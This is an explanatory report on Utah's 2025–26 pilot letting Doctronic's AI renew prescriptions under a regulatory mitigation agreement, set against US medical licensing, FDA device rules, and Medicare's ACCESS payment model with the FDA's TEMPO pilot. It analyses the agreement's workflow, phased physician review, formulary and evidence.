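# Utah's Doctronic prescription pilot and the 2026 federal push for AI in medical care

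## Who regulates medicine, medical software and Medicare payment in the United States

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot program in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for drugs that patients already take. Physicians check every renewal in the first phase. In a later phase, the system may send renewals to the pharmacy without a physician's prior approval. Between December 2025 and mid-January 2026, federal agencies eased oversight of some medical software and wearable devices, opened a route for digital health devices that have not yet passed federal review, announced a new form of Medicare payment for technology-supported care, and launched a program to fund an AI agent for heart disease.

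State governments decide who may practice medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, and some software counts as a device. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) decides what Medicare pays for. Medicare is the public insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) funds research but does not regulate. A company with a medical AI product may therefore need state permission for one thing and federal permission for another, and neither replaces the other.

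### States license the people who prescribe

The Tenth Amendment leaves the regulation of doctors to the states. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, every state has a law, usually called a Medical Practice Act, that defines the practice of medicine and gives a board authority to enforce the definition. The boards issue licenses, investigate complaints and discipline physicians. Utah's definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, covers diagnosing, treating and prescribing "for any human disease, ailment, injury". Utah's Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL) administers the licenses.

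Federal law relies on these state licenses. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The states issue those licenses, so a state that decides who counts as a practitioner also decides who can write a prescription that satisfies the federal rule. Congress has also kept the FDA out of treatment decisions. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), federal device law does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe a legally marketed device for any condition. The FDA controls what the manufacturer sells and how the manufacturer labels it, and the doctor decides how to use it.

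Most state laws on medicine and pharmacy are written on the assumption that the practitioner is human, according to the law firm Quarles & Brady's *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Some states have begun to make this assumption explicit. Oregon, for example, has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026. Utah has instead used a contract, called a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state agrees not to apply specified rules to one company's AI product for a limited, supervised period. Such agreements apply only to state rules and do not override the FDA, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

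Congress could change this division of authority. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill now before Congress, would allow AI systems to prescribe FDA-approved drugs, but only where state law also authorizes the technology to do so. President Trump has ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national policy, and it began work in January 2026. As of August 2026, it was unclear whether the task force was reviewing any state law on AI in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026).

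### The FDA regulates products by intended use and risk

The FDA's authority over software depends on what the maker intends it to do. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them: software for running a health care facility, keeping electronic patient records, storing or displaying certain data, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle with no connection to a disease. Software that gives recommendations to clinicians is also excluded if it meets certain conditions. The FDA can therefore have authority over a heart-rate calculation in a product sold to detect an abnormal heart rhythm, but not over the same calculation in a fitness app.

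Once a product is a device, its risk determines how much review it needs. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Premarket authorization is the FDA's permission to sell a device for a stated use, and a company can obtain it in three ways, which the agency describes in FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* and FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*:

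- **510(k) clearance.** The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Most Class II devices take this route, and most Class I devices are exempt from it.
- **De Novo classification.** The device carries low or moderate risk, but nothing comparable is on the market.
- **Premarket approval.** The device carries high risk, and the company has to submit clinical data to support its claims. Most Class III devices need this.

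According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026. Most came through the 510(k) route, and most serve radiology, cardiology and neurology. None appeared to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2026, however, the agency gave a "breakthrough" designation to a generative AI product, a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The designation brings faster review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

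Device makers must register with the FDA, run a quality management system, and report incidents in which a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. A company whose software is not legally a device has none of these duties toward the FDA, so the agency may never learn of harm the software causes. Even software that counts as a device fits awkwardly into the rules, because Congress designed them for hardware. The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but developers revise AI models often. Since 2022, companies have been able to include a plan for future changes in their application, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission.

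### Law, guidance and enforcement discretion

Statutes bind everyone, as do regulations that an agency adopts through formal rulemaking. Guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law and plans to act, does not bind companies or courts. The FDA can issue or withdraw guidance far more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

Agencies often use guidance to announce enforcement discretion, which is a choice not to enforce a requirement that still applies. The FDA does this for some low-risk wearables that estimate measures such as blood oxygen or blood pressure for wellness purposes. Companies can then sell these products without review, as they can with software that Congress has excluded from the FDA's authority. Unlike with excluded software, though, the FDA keeps its authority over these products and could start using it again under a new policy.

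People can still sue when a regulator chooses not to act. Consumers have sued the makers of health-related apps and wearables under state privacy, consumer protection and product liability laws. In August 2026, most of these cases were at an early stage, and the Congressional Research Service knew of no ruling on the merits.

### Medicare payment and federal research money

The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Regulation* (2026) observes that CMS influences AI mainly through what it pays for. CMS does not license doctors or authorize devices. But a company can hold every permission it needs and still have few customers if no insurer pays for its product, and Medicare is the largest insurer of the older patients who have most of the country's chronic disease.

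Within CMS, the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, or Innovation Center, runs time-limited experiments called models. Under its founding statute, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*, its purpose is to test new ways to pay for and deliver care that reduce spending while preserving or improving quality. Participants in a model work under different payment rules from the rest of Medicare. The government may expand a model, including nationwide, if it cuts spending without lowering quality or improves quality without raising spending. CMS's *Developing Innovation Models* explains that this decision is based on CMS's own evaluations and a certification by its Chief Actuary, and that an expanded model may not deny or limit benefits.

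The center's record so far is a reason for caution about any new model. Congress gives the center $10 billion per decade, and early projections showed net savings. But in September 2023 the Congressional Budget Office found that the center had increased federal spending by $5.4 billion between fiscal years 2011 and 2020. GAO, the audit office of Congress, repeated that figure in 2026.

ARPA-H, like the FDA and CMS, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Congress created ARPA-H in 2022 to pay for ambitious health research. A team that builds a medical device with ARPA-H money still has to go to the FDA before selling it.

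### How a prescription renewal works

A prescription usually comes with a number of refills, which the pharmacy can dispense without contacting the prescriber. When the refills run out or the prescription expires, the patient needs a renewal, a new authorization to continue the same drug. Ross Coder, a pharmacy manager at the Pennsylvania health system Geisinger, explains in *Get your questions answered about managing your prescription meds* (2026) that patients can manage refills themselves, but a renewal is up to the doctor. Gomez (2026), in *Refill vs Renewal*, gives patients of a US Army hospital the same explanation and adds that the provider must evaluate the patient's condition before writing the new prescription.

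People often call renewals "refills". The Texas Medical Board's *What if a prescriber is just approving a refill?* addresses this confusion and explains that when a doctor issues an unchanged prescription again, it counts as a new prescription in Texas. Utah's AI office also uses "refill" for what Doctronic's system does. Strictly speaking, these are renewals, because somebody has to decide again that the patient should stay on the drug.

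State law affects how often a prescription must be renewed. For three decades, Utah prescriptions for non-controlled drugs could be refilled for one year at most. The Utah Legislature's *Prescription Medication Amendments* (2026) raised the limit to two years. Sheard and Harvey (2026) explain in *Updates to Prescription Refills in Utah* that the change covers prescriptions written on or after May 6, 2026, and that prescribers still choose the number of refills and may set an earlier expiry date if a patient needs monitoring. A stable patient whose doctor allows refills for the full two years will need renewals half as often.

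*Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* (Prudencio and Kim, 2021) describes how a clinic in Hilo, Hawaii, handles prescription renewal requests. Requests come from the patient, or from the pharmacy by phone, fax or electronic message. For faxed requests, a pharmacy student checks the patient's chart for drug interactions, recent laboratory results, signs that the drug is working and a scheduled follow-up appointment. For the diabetes drug metformin, the student looks at kidney and liver tests and long-term blood sugar. A supervising pharmacist reviews any recommendation before it goes to the patient's physician or nurse practitioner, who decides whether to write the new prescription.

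Over nearly two years the students made 184 recommendations, and the prescribers accepted 128 of them. The largest group, 75, concerned only the quantity of tablets or the number of refills, but 43 called for laboratory tests and 23 for an appointment. These results show that a careful reviewer sometimes finds a problem with a routine renewal, but Prudencio and Kim do not report how many requests the students reviewed, so we cannot calculate how often this happens.

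Some other clinics let pharmacists renew prescriptions on their own if the case meets the conditions of a written protocol. At MedStar Health, nurse practitioners working remotely handle many requests for the primary care doctors. One doctor quoted in *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* said that these nurses look back through the record and notice, for example, that a patient has not had a visit in a year and a half. In each of these arrangements, the person who takes over the task holds a professional license.

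### Three roles for software

Software can take part in a renewal in three ways. Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for several years and has no refills left. Lisinopril can affect the kidneys and raise potassium in the blood, so whoever renews it should know whether she has had a recent blood test.

**The software informs a clinician.** A patient's pharmacy sends a request to her doctor. The software shows her last blood pressure reading and the date of her last visit next to the request, and adds a red mark because her blood test is out of date. The doctor reads this and decides whether to approve the request.

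The Mayo Clinic built a tool of this kind, and Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, measured its effect in two groups of clinics. Only 46% of 19,968 requests for blood pressure drugs met all the monitoring criteria, but clinicians approved 90%, including at least four-fifths of those that failed. Blood pressure control improved no more than in comparison clinics without the tool. Approving a request despite a missing test is not always a mistake, because a gap in treatment carries its own risk and the doctor can order the test afterwards. But Matulis and colleagues suspect that heavy message volumes left clinicians little time to look closely.

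**The software acts once a clinician approves.** The woman answers the software's questions about side effects, symptoms and other medicines. The software checks her answers against the information it has and prepares a renewal. A physician must then approve the renewal, and can refuse or ask for the blood test first. Her protection depends on how carefully the physician reviews the request, and the Mayo figures suggest that a busy clinician may approve most requests.

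In an autonomous renewal, the software asks the woman the same questions and then sends the renewal directly to the pharmacy. A pharmacist still fills the order and can question it, and the software may be set to pass the case to a clinician if she reports something worrying, such as fainting. But no physician has considered her case before the order goes out. A physician who audits the records a week later can correct the next renewal, but the woman may already have taken the tablets.

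Software that only provides information raises few new questions under state licensing law, because a licensed person writes the prescription. Software that renews prescriptions autonomously raises a direct licensing question, which Utah's arrangement addresses by keeping a licensed physician's name on every prescription. Whether such software is also a medical device under federal law came into dispute in 2026.

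The state and federal measures began in this order:

- **October 2025:** Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which the state announced in January 2026
- **December 2025:** ACCESS, a Medicare payment model
- **December 2025:** TEMPO, an FDA pilot for digital health devices
- **January 6, 2026:** FDA guidance on decision software and wearables
- **January 13, 2026:** ADVOCATE, an ARPA-H research program

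## October 2025: Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah could sign this agreement because of a law it passed the year before. Senate Bill 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), took effect on May 1, 2024, and created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) inside the state's Department of Commerce, which also contains DOPL, the licensing division.

For ordinary businesses, SB 149 mostly adds duties. A company cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that a generative AI system made the false statement. Anyone who provides the services of a licensed occupation must disclose when a client is dealing with generative AI, and must still meet all the requirements of the occupation. An AI system that authorizes prescriptions without a medical license would not meet those requirements.

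The same law provides a way around the problem by letting OAIP sign regulatory mitigation agreements with companies. OAIP does this through its Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, a program that studies the risks and benefits of AI products and recommends changes to state law. It reports the results to a legislative committee each year before November 30. Lawmakers treated the arrangement as an experiment and set the AI act to expire on May 1, 2025. They have since extended it to July 1, 2027, according to a later update to *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework* (Werner, 2024).

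The National Law Review describes two agreements made under the program before Doctronic's. One was with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and the other was with Dentacor, for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

### How a company gets an agreement, and how it ends

A company that wants an agreement has to show OAIP five things:

- It has the expertise to develop and test the technology responsibly.
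- It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
- The product offers potentially substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the risks of lighter enforcement.
- It has an effective plan to monitor and minimize those risks.
- The scale, scope and duration of the test are suitably limited.

To meet the law's benefit requirement, a company has to show only that benefits are possible. Unlike the FDA's rules for high-risk devices, the law does not require clinical data.

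The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) cannot grant an exception alone. According to the office, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign, and in most cases that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's (OAIP's) *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the office's current eight-step procedure for health care companies. After an informal conversation, the company submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages and meets OAIP to discuss it. It then writes an extended proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more. OAIP reviews this internally, sends it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, and meets the company again to discuss the findings. Next, the company provides its privacy policy, insurance documents and a demonstration version of the product, which OAIP staff try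 to make fail. In the last two steps, the two sides negotiate the terms and sign the agreement.

Doctronic's published proposal is ten pages long. A company applying today would have to write at least twice as much. Several medical professionals reviewed the Doctronic pilot before launch and suggested a large number of changes, many of which were adopted, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The department did not name the reviewers or list the changes.

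OAIP can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in it. The company can also withdraw. If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, OAIP can ask for a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void and DOPL can enforce the usual rules again. DOPL had to sign the agreement but has no separate right to end it.

An agreement's initial term is at most 12 months. Under the 2024 law and the contract Doctronic signed, the company could request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the term ended. As amended in 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) allows two extensions, for a maximum of three years, and requires OAIP to conduct regular audits while an agreement is in force. Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026, and continuing past it required a new decision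 from OAIP.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Doctronic is a New York startup. Since September 2023 it has run a free AI chat service for health questions, and it sells $39 video visits with licensed doctors. In its proposal it reported more than 14 million chats and a network of over 100 doctors in Utah. The company approached the state about automating renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

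Zach Boyd, OAIP's director, and Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, signed the agreement on October 23, 2025. Mark Steinagel, DOPL's director, signed the next day. The signed contract the state published is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The service went live in December, according to the Deseret News, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026.

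The contract has three attachments. Schedule A contains the legal relief, Schedule B is Doctronic's proposal, and Schedule C is the formulary, which lists the drugs that the AI may renew.

Under Schedule A, Doctronic may use its AI to "authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription" to a pharmacist licensed in Utah. DOPL promises not to treat this as unlawful conduct, the legal category that covers working in a licensed profession without a license. The promise applies only to the kind of renewals described in the proposal, and only while Doctronic follows the agreement. It does not cover the company's chat service or video visits.

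Schedule A also adapts Utah's telehealth law, which sets duties for providers who treat patients remotely. The AI has to meet most of these duties, but the agreement changes how it can do so. For example, a human provider has to document the patient's clinical history and current symptoms, but the AI counts as complying if it follows the workflow in the proposal. Unlike a human provider, the AI does not have to generate medical records and make them available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision the AI makes, so an auditor could reconstruct a case. But the workflow has no step for telling the patient's regular doctor about the renewal.

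DOPL also agreed not to act against the licensed physician named on each prescription for unlawful or unprofessional conduct. This protection applies only if the physician's sole role in the renewal is to be the named prescriber and the physician does not interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. Read literally, the clause would not protect a doctor who takes a pharmacist's call about a renewal. It would probably not protect a doctor who reviews and approves a case either, because that doctor has done more than serve as the named prescriber. The protection therefore matters most once the AI can send renewals without approval.

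The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that the licensing standards for the professionals in its pilots are "untouched". The standards remain law, but DOPL has agreed not to enforce them against a named prescriber who meets the two conditions.

Every legal requirement the agreement does not expressly waive still applies, including federal law and all privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure law. Harmed patients keep any legal remedy they had before, as does every part of the state government except DOPL. Doctronic must obtain any federal permits it needs, though the agreement does not mention the FDA. The company must also protect OAIP and DOPL from claims that arise from its work. It may not sell users' data or use it for advertising, even with names removed.

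### One renewal, step by step

Schedule B is binding because the agreement requires Doctronic to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal.

The patient asks for a prescription renewal on Doctronic's website. The company must then tell her its name and contact details, that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share her data, and how she can complain to OAIP. She must acknowledge this notice before she can continue. She also creates a free account.

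An outside company confirms the patient's identity. The proposal names CLEAR and ID.me as likely partners and requires them to meet a federal standard for remote identity checks. The check should stop patients from opening several accounts to get the same drug repeatedly.

The patient photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image recognition software reads the drug, dose and patient name on the label, and compares the name with her verified identity. If the software cannot read the label or match the name, the process stops and she receives an email address for technical support.

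Doctronic then looks her up in Surescripts, a national network that carries electronic prescriptions and medication histories. If the search finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah. This could happen if her bottle says 10 milligrams but her doctor raised the dose to 20 last month.

**Medical assessment.** The AI now asks her questions under eight headings. In the case of lisinopril, they might cover the following:

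| Part of the assessment | What it could mean for lisinopril |
|---|---|
| Medication | Which tablet she takes, at what dose and how often |
| Indication | Whether she takes it for high blood pressure or heart failure |
| Effectiveness | Whether her recent blood pressure readings are in range |
| Safety | Whether she has a new cough, dizziness or swelling of the face |
| Interactions | Whether she takes potassium supplements or regular ibuprofen |
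| Clinical status | Whether she has a new illness, and has had her kidney and potassium tests |
| Allergies | Whether she has reacted to any drug since the last prescription |
| Symptoms | Whether she has had fainting, chest pain or shortness of breath |

The headings come from the proposal, and the right-hand column is an illustration. The AI gets its information from the photograph, the Surescripts record and the woman herself. The proposal does not include access to her electronic health record, so the AI would ask whether she has had her blood test but would not see the result. A patient can easily misremember the date of a test or not know that the potassium level was high. The student pharmacists in Hilo could have found the date and the potassium level in the chart.

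**Decision.** The AI applies clinical guidelines to her answers. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it prepares one for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system then sends the renewal to her chosen pharmacy, but during the first phase a physician must approve it before it is sent. The AI cannot change her dose or start a new drug. If her case falls outside the guidelines, is too complex or contains conflicting information, it goes to a physician. She can also ask for a physician at any point.

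The renewal reaches the pharmacy labeled as AI-generated. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician before dispensing the drug. After a limited number of renewals, the patient needs an in-person or telehealth visit with a Utah clinician. The agreement provides that the limit for each drug will follow the accepted standard of care, but does not specify a number.

A second AI system monitors the first one's conversations for statements that depart from medical guidelines, and a language model grades every patient interaction afterwards. This could catch some mistakes quickly, but both systems depend on what the patient has reported. If a patient forgets to mention a potassium supplement and Surescripts has no record of it, neither system will have that information.

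### Three phases of physician review

The proposal reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, if the AI handled 1,000 renewals in a month, physicians would look at 50 to 100 of them. Physicians also analyze the escalated cases every quarter and review the system's performance and clinical outcomes once a year.

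Press accounts of these numbers differ. Fortune (2026), citing interviews with Doctronic's founders, reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and then sample 10%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also put the threshold at 250 per medication class. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* gave it as 250 refills in total, followed directly by a 10% sample. The contract that the parties signed in October refers to 250 patients, with no division by drug, and requires full review of the next 1,000. The formulary has nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would mean 2,250 renewals with prior approval. The state later adopted a threshold for each medication group.

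A sample of 250 patients is small for a list of 192 drugs. It averages little more than one patient per drug, and the most common drugs would account for most of the cases. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 patients without a dangerous renewal, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. Phase two therefore provides much better evidence than phase one.

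The proposal also lists what Doctronic has to measure. Phase one covers the share of requests the AI approves, how often the AI and the physicians agree, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy without a technical problem. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes.

The October text sets no passing score for any of these measures. Doctronic has to report its concordance rate, but the text does not specify what rate would allow it to move to phase two or what rate would stop the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in April 2026 that Doctronic had to show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two could begin. This condition is sensible, but without a number it leaves the decision to OAIP's judgment. OAIP's director can also amend the proposal in writing after consulting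 DOPL, so the state can change the thresholds without negotiating a new agreement.

### The formulary

Schedule C contains 192 generic drugs or combinations in nine classes:

| Class | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and inflammation, including asthma and allergy | 50 | Ibuprofen, albuterol, prednisone |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | Lisinopril, atorvastatin, metoprolol |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole, ondansetron, folic acid |
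| Mental and brain health | 21 | Sertraline, bupropion, donepezil |
| Women's health | 15 | Birth control pills, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine |
| Eye | 8 | Latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin, sildenafil |
| Blood thinners | 5 | Apixaban, clopidogrel |

Most reports give the total number of drugs as 190 or 191. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* gives a total of 190 but lists 191, and it omits the lidocaine patch that appears in the agreement.

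Doctronic says the list of drugs the AI may renew leaves out controlled substances (such as narcotics and stimulants), injectable drugs, and antibiotics for short illnesses. Independent pharmacists reviewed the list and the state approved it. The agreement bars the AI from renewing any drug not on it. Some news reports say "pain management" drugs are excluded, but this can only mean the stronger ones, since the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

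The risks of these drugs vary widely. Vitamin C, melatonin and the allergy drug loratadine are available without a prescription. A patient who takes too much or too little apixaban can have a serious bleed or a stroke. Patients who take levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid need periodic blood tests to keep the dose right. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. The state later removed it from the list, along with a headache medicine containing butalbital.

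Doctronic describes the drugs on the list as "maintenance medications", which patients take continuously for a lasting condition, but some entries don't fit. Benzonatate treats coughs, and another entry is a combination cough-and-cold medicine. Ketorolac is a strong painkiller, and patients should not take the tablets for more than five days, so a 30-day renewal would rarely make sense. The list also gives no doses or forms. Doctronic's web page lists Depo-Provera, a contraceptive injection, as a brand of medroxyprogesterone, even though the company excludes injectables. The list alone doesn't rule out such requests, though the workflow may well stop them.

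### Fees and reports

Doctronic charges $4 for each renewal. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company considers the fee temporary and may lower it as the program grows, or seek coverage from insurers. The October agreement does not set a price, although Doctronic promised not to charge for the account or the identity and label checks. The company has also bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI, though the agreement does not require it.

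Every month Doctronic has to send OAIP a report with:

- the number of renewal requests the AI accepted and the number it denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed
- observations from the company's own physicians
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without patients' names
- information about users' complaints

Doctronic must also report any harm to a patient's health from a renewal, but only if it learns of the harm. A patient who faints because of a drug interaction will probably call her own doctor or go to an emergency room, and neither has a duty under the agreement to tell Doctronic. Full physician review can find decisions that look wrong from the records, but not what happened to patients afterwards. That would take follow-up, which the monthly reports do not require. Within 30 days of the end of the agreement,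 Doctronic must give OAIP a final report on harm, complaints and legal action.

### Why Utah and Doctronic chose renewals

Utah and Doctronic both present prescription renewals as common, costly and fairly safe to automate. In its proposal, Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, or after asking standard questions. It also argues that the drug is already familiar, because a licensed clinician prescribed it and the patient has taken it. The company concludes that renewals carry less risk than other medical encounters and should receive less regulatory scrutiny. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly says that the task is narrow and that "the safety question is easy to state plainly".

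The state also has a shortage of doctors. Doctronic's proposal cites a newspaper report that all but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A patient who runs out of refills may have to wait for an appointment or travel a long way to see a doctor. Patients often learn at the pharmacy counter that a prescription has expired, and the pharmacist then has to take time to contact the doctor's office. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the proposal interested the state as a way to address a public health problem and use the health care workforce efficiently.

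Doctronic's founders chose Utah partly because they considered its program for AI companies the most mature in the country. The state wanted evidence for future legislation. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that collecting this evidence "would not be legally possible without the sandbox".

The largest figures cited in support of the pilot concern missed medication. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) puts renewals at roughly 80% of all medication activity, but gives no source and does not define "medication activity". In the same release, Doctronic's other chief executive, the physician Adam Oskowitz, blames missed medication for more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs. The company's proposal puts the figure at $100 billion to $300 billion. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that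 missed medication also causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that "friction" in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem.

These figures describe a much larger problem than the one the pilot addresses. People stop taking drugs because of side effects, because they forget, or because they feel well and see no need to continue, and easier renewals help with none of these. Even Pavelle's 30% includes patients who can't afford their medicine. Neither the proposal nor the news release estimates how many Utahns miss doses because they are waiting for a renewal, which one would need to know to predict the pilot's benefit.

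Doctronic also cited its own study of 500 urgent care cases, which did not test prescription renewals. A better argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals are often not very careful, as the Mayo Clinic figures suggest. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects and other medicines could be more thorough than a doctor clearing an inbox at the end of the day. But it may not make better decisions, particularly if it cannot see the patient's laboratory results.

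Doctors can also prevent some of these lapses more simply, by authorizing more refills at the start, up to Utah's new two-year limit. A patient may then go longer without anyone asking whether the drug still suits her, whereas Doctronic's 30- to 90-day renewals would bring her back for questions several times a year.

According to the January news release, the pilot would track whether patients take their medication more reliably, along with safety, access and cost. However, the agreement's benchmarks do not include adherence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* explains that the office put safety first and scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. The state therefore could not properly test its main reason for approving the pilot unless the pilot advanced beyond phase one.

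## December 2025: Medicare's ACCESS payments and the FDA's TEMPO pilot

In December 2025, the month Doctronic's service went live in Utah, CMS announced a new way for Medicare to pay for software-supported care. Under the ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), Medicare pays an organization a fixed amount to manage a patient's chronic condition for a year. The organization earns the full amount only if enough of its patients reach set health targets. The FDA launched a companion pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which lets selected companies supply digital health devices for ACCESS care before the FDA has authorized them.

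### Why Medicare paid for little of this care

Original Medicare, the part of the program that the government runs itself, mostly pays for each service separately. A doctor submits a claim with a billing code and receives a set fee. This works for an office visit but works badly for an app that collects a patient's blood pressure every morning, reminds her to take her tablets and alerts a nurse twice a year, because most of that activity has no code. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* adds that new services need approval through a central process that can be slow and hard for new companies to enter.

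Medicare already paid for a few activities of this kind, such as supplying a digital mental health device or setting up remote monitoring of a patient's therapy. CMS could have added more codes, but it feared the cost. Doctors can bill for only as many visits as they can fit in a day, but software has no such limit, so a fee for every message or reading would reward companies for sending more of them.

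Companies could also sell to organizations that are already responsible for a patient's total costs, such as accountable care organizations (groups of providers that share in any savings they achieve) and private Medicare Advantage plans. According to CMS, this has not worked well either. A large plan may choose only one vendor for each condition. Plans also struggle to work out how much one app saved when a patient uses several, and companies have to negotiate every contract separately.

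Most digital health companies therefore serve people with commercial insurance. CMS counts more than 10,000 organizations in the field and over $10 billion of investment in 2024. It argues that older patients are missing out on these services, and cites "emerging evidence" that many of them cost less than ordinary care and achieve similar or better results. A fixed payment removes the need for a separate billing code for each activity, and making part of it depend on results gives the company a reason to provide effective care.

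### Who can take part, and what Medicare pays

To join ACCESS, an organization must be enrolled in Medicare Part B, which covers outpatient care. Equipment suppliers and laboratories cannot join. The organization must appoint a physician responsible for the quality of care, and its clinicians need state licenses and their own Medicare enrollment. An app developer can join only by enrolling in Medicare as a health care provider.

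Patients must have Original Medicare, not a Medicare Advantage plan. They sign up directly with an organization and do not need a referral. After 90 days they can leave or switch to another.

ACCESS began with four groups of conditions, which CMS calls tracks. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets these annual amounts per patient through December 2027:

| Track | Qualifying conditions | First year | Each later year |
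|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or at least two of: abnormal cholesterol, prediabetes, and obesity (or overweight with a large waist) | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, stage 3 kidney disease, or cardiovascular disease from narrowed arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Musculoskeletal | Bone, joint or muscle pain lasting more than three months | $180 | None |
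| Behavioral health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

These are maximum amounts. Medicare pays 80% and the patient owes 20%, although an organization may waive the patient's share if it does so for everyone. The payment covers all the qualifying conditions a patient has within the track. It does not cover drugs, laboratory tests or scans, which other providers bill separately. In the first two tracks it must cover a blood pressure cuff that sends readings over the cellular network, and CMS adds $15 in the first year for rural patients because their cuffs cost more to deliver and support.

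An organization that joins gives up its ordinary Medicare fees for the patients it enrolls while they are in the model. This matters little to a company that has never billed Medicare. A primary care practice would lose its office visit fees for those patients, so it has much less reason to join.

### The health targets

A patient with high blood pressure meets CMS's target if her final systolic reading, the higher of the two numbers, is below 130 mm Hg or at least 15 points lower than when she started. The 15-point drop is harder to achieve than the 10-point drop CMS had earlier used as an example. A patient who starts at 160 meets the target at 145, even though CMS treats a reading below 130 as the clinical goal.

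She also has a weight target, even if she joined only because of her blood pressure. She can meet it by losing 5% of her weight, or by ending with a body mass index (BMI) below 30, the threshold for obesity, without gaining more than 5%. If she also has prediabetes or abnormal cholesterol, she has a target for each.

Some of the targets in the other tracks are:

- **Diabetes:** long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) below 7.5%, or a fall of one percentage point
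- **Depression:** a fall of five points on a standard questionnaire, the PHQ-9, for patients who start with a score of 10 or more
- **Low back pain:** a fall of eight points on a 100-point disability questionnaire

A patient counts as a success only if she meets every required target and the organization reports all her measurements on time. A patient who reaches her blood pressure target but not her weight target counts as a failure, as does one who quits or stops responding. CMS does not count patients who move away or lose eligibility.

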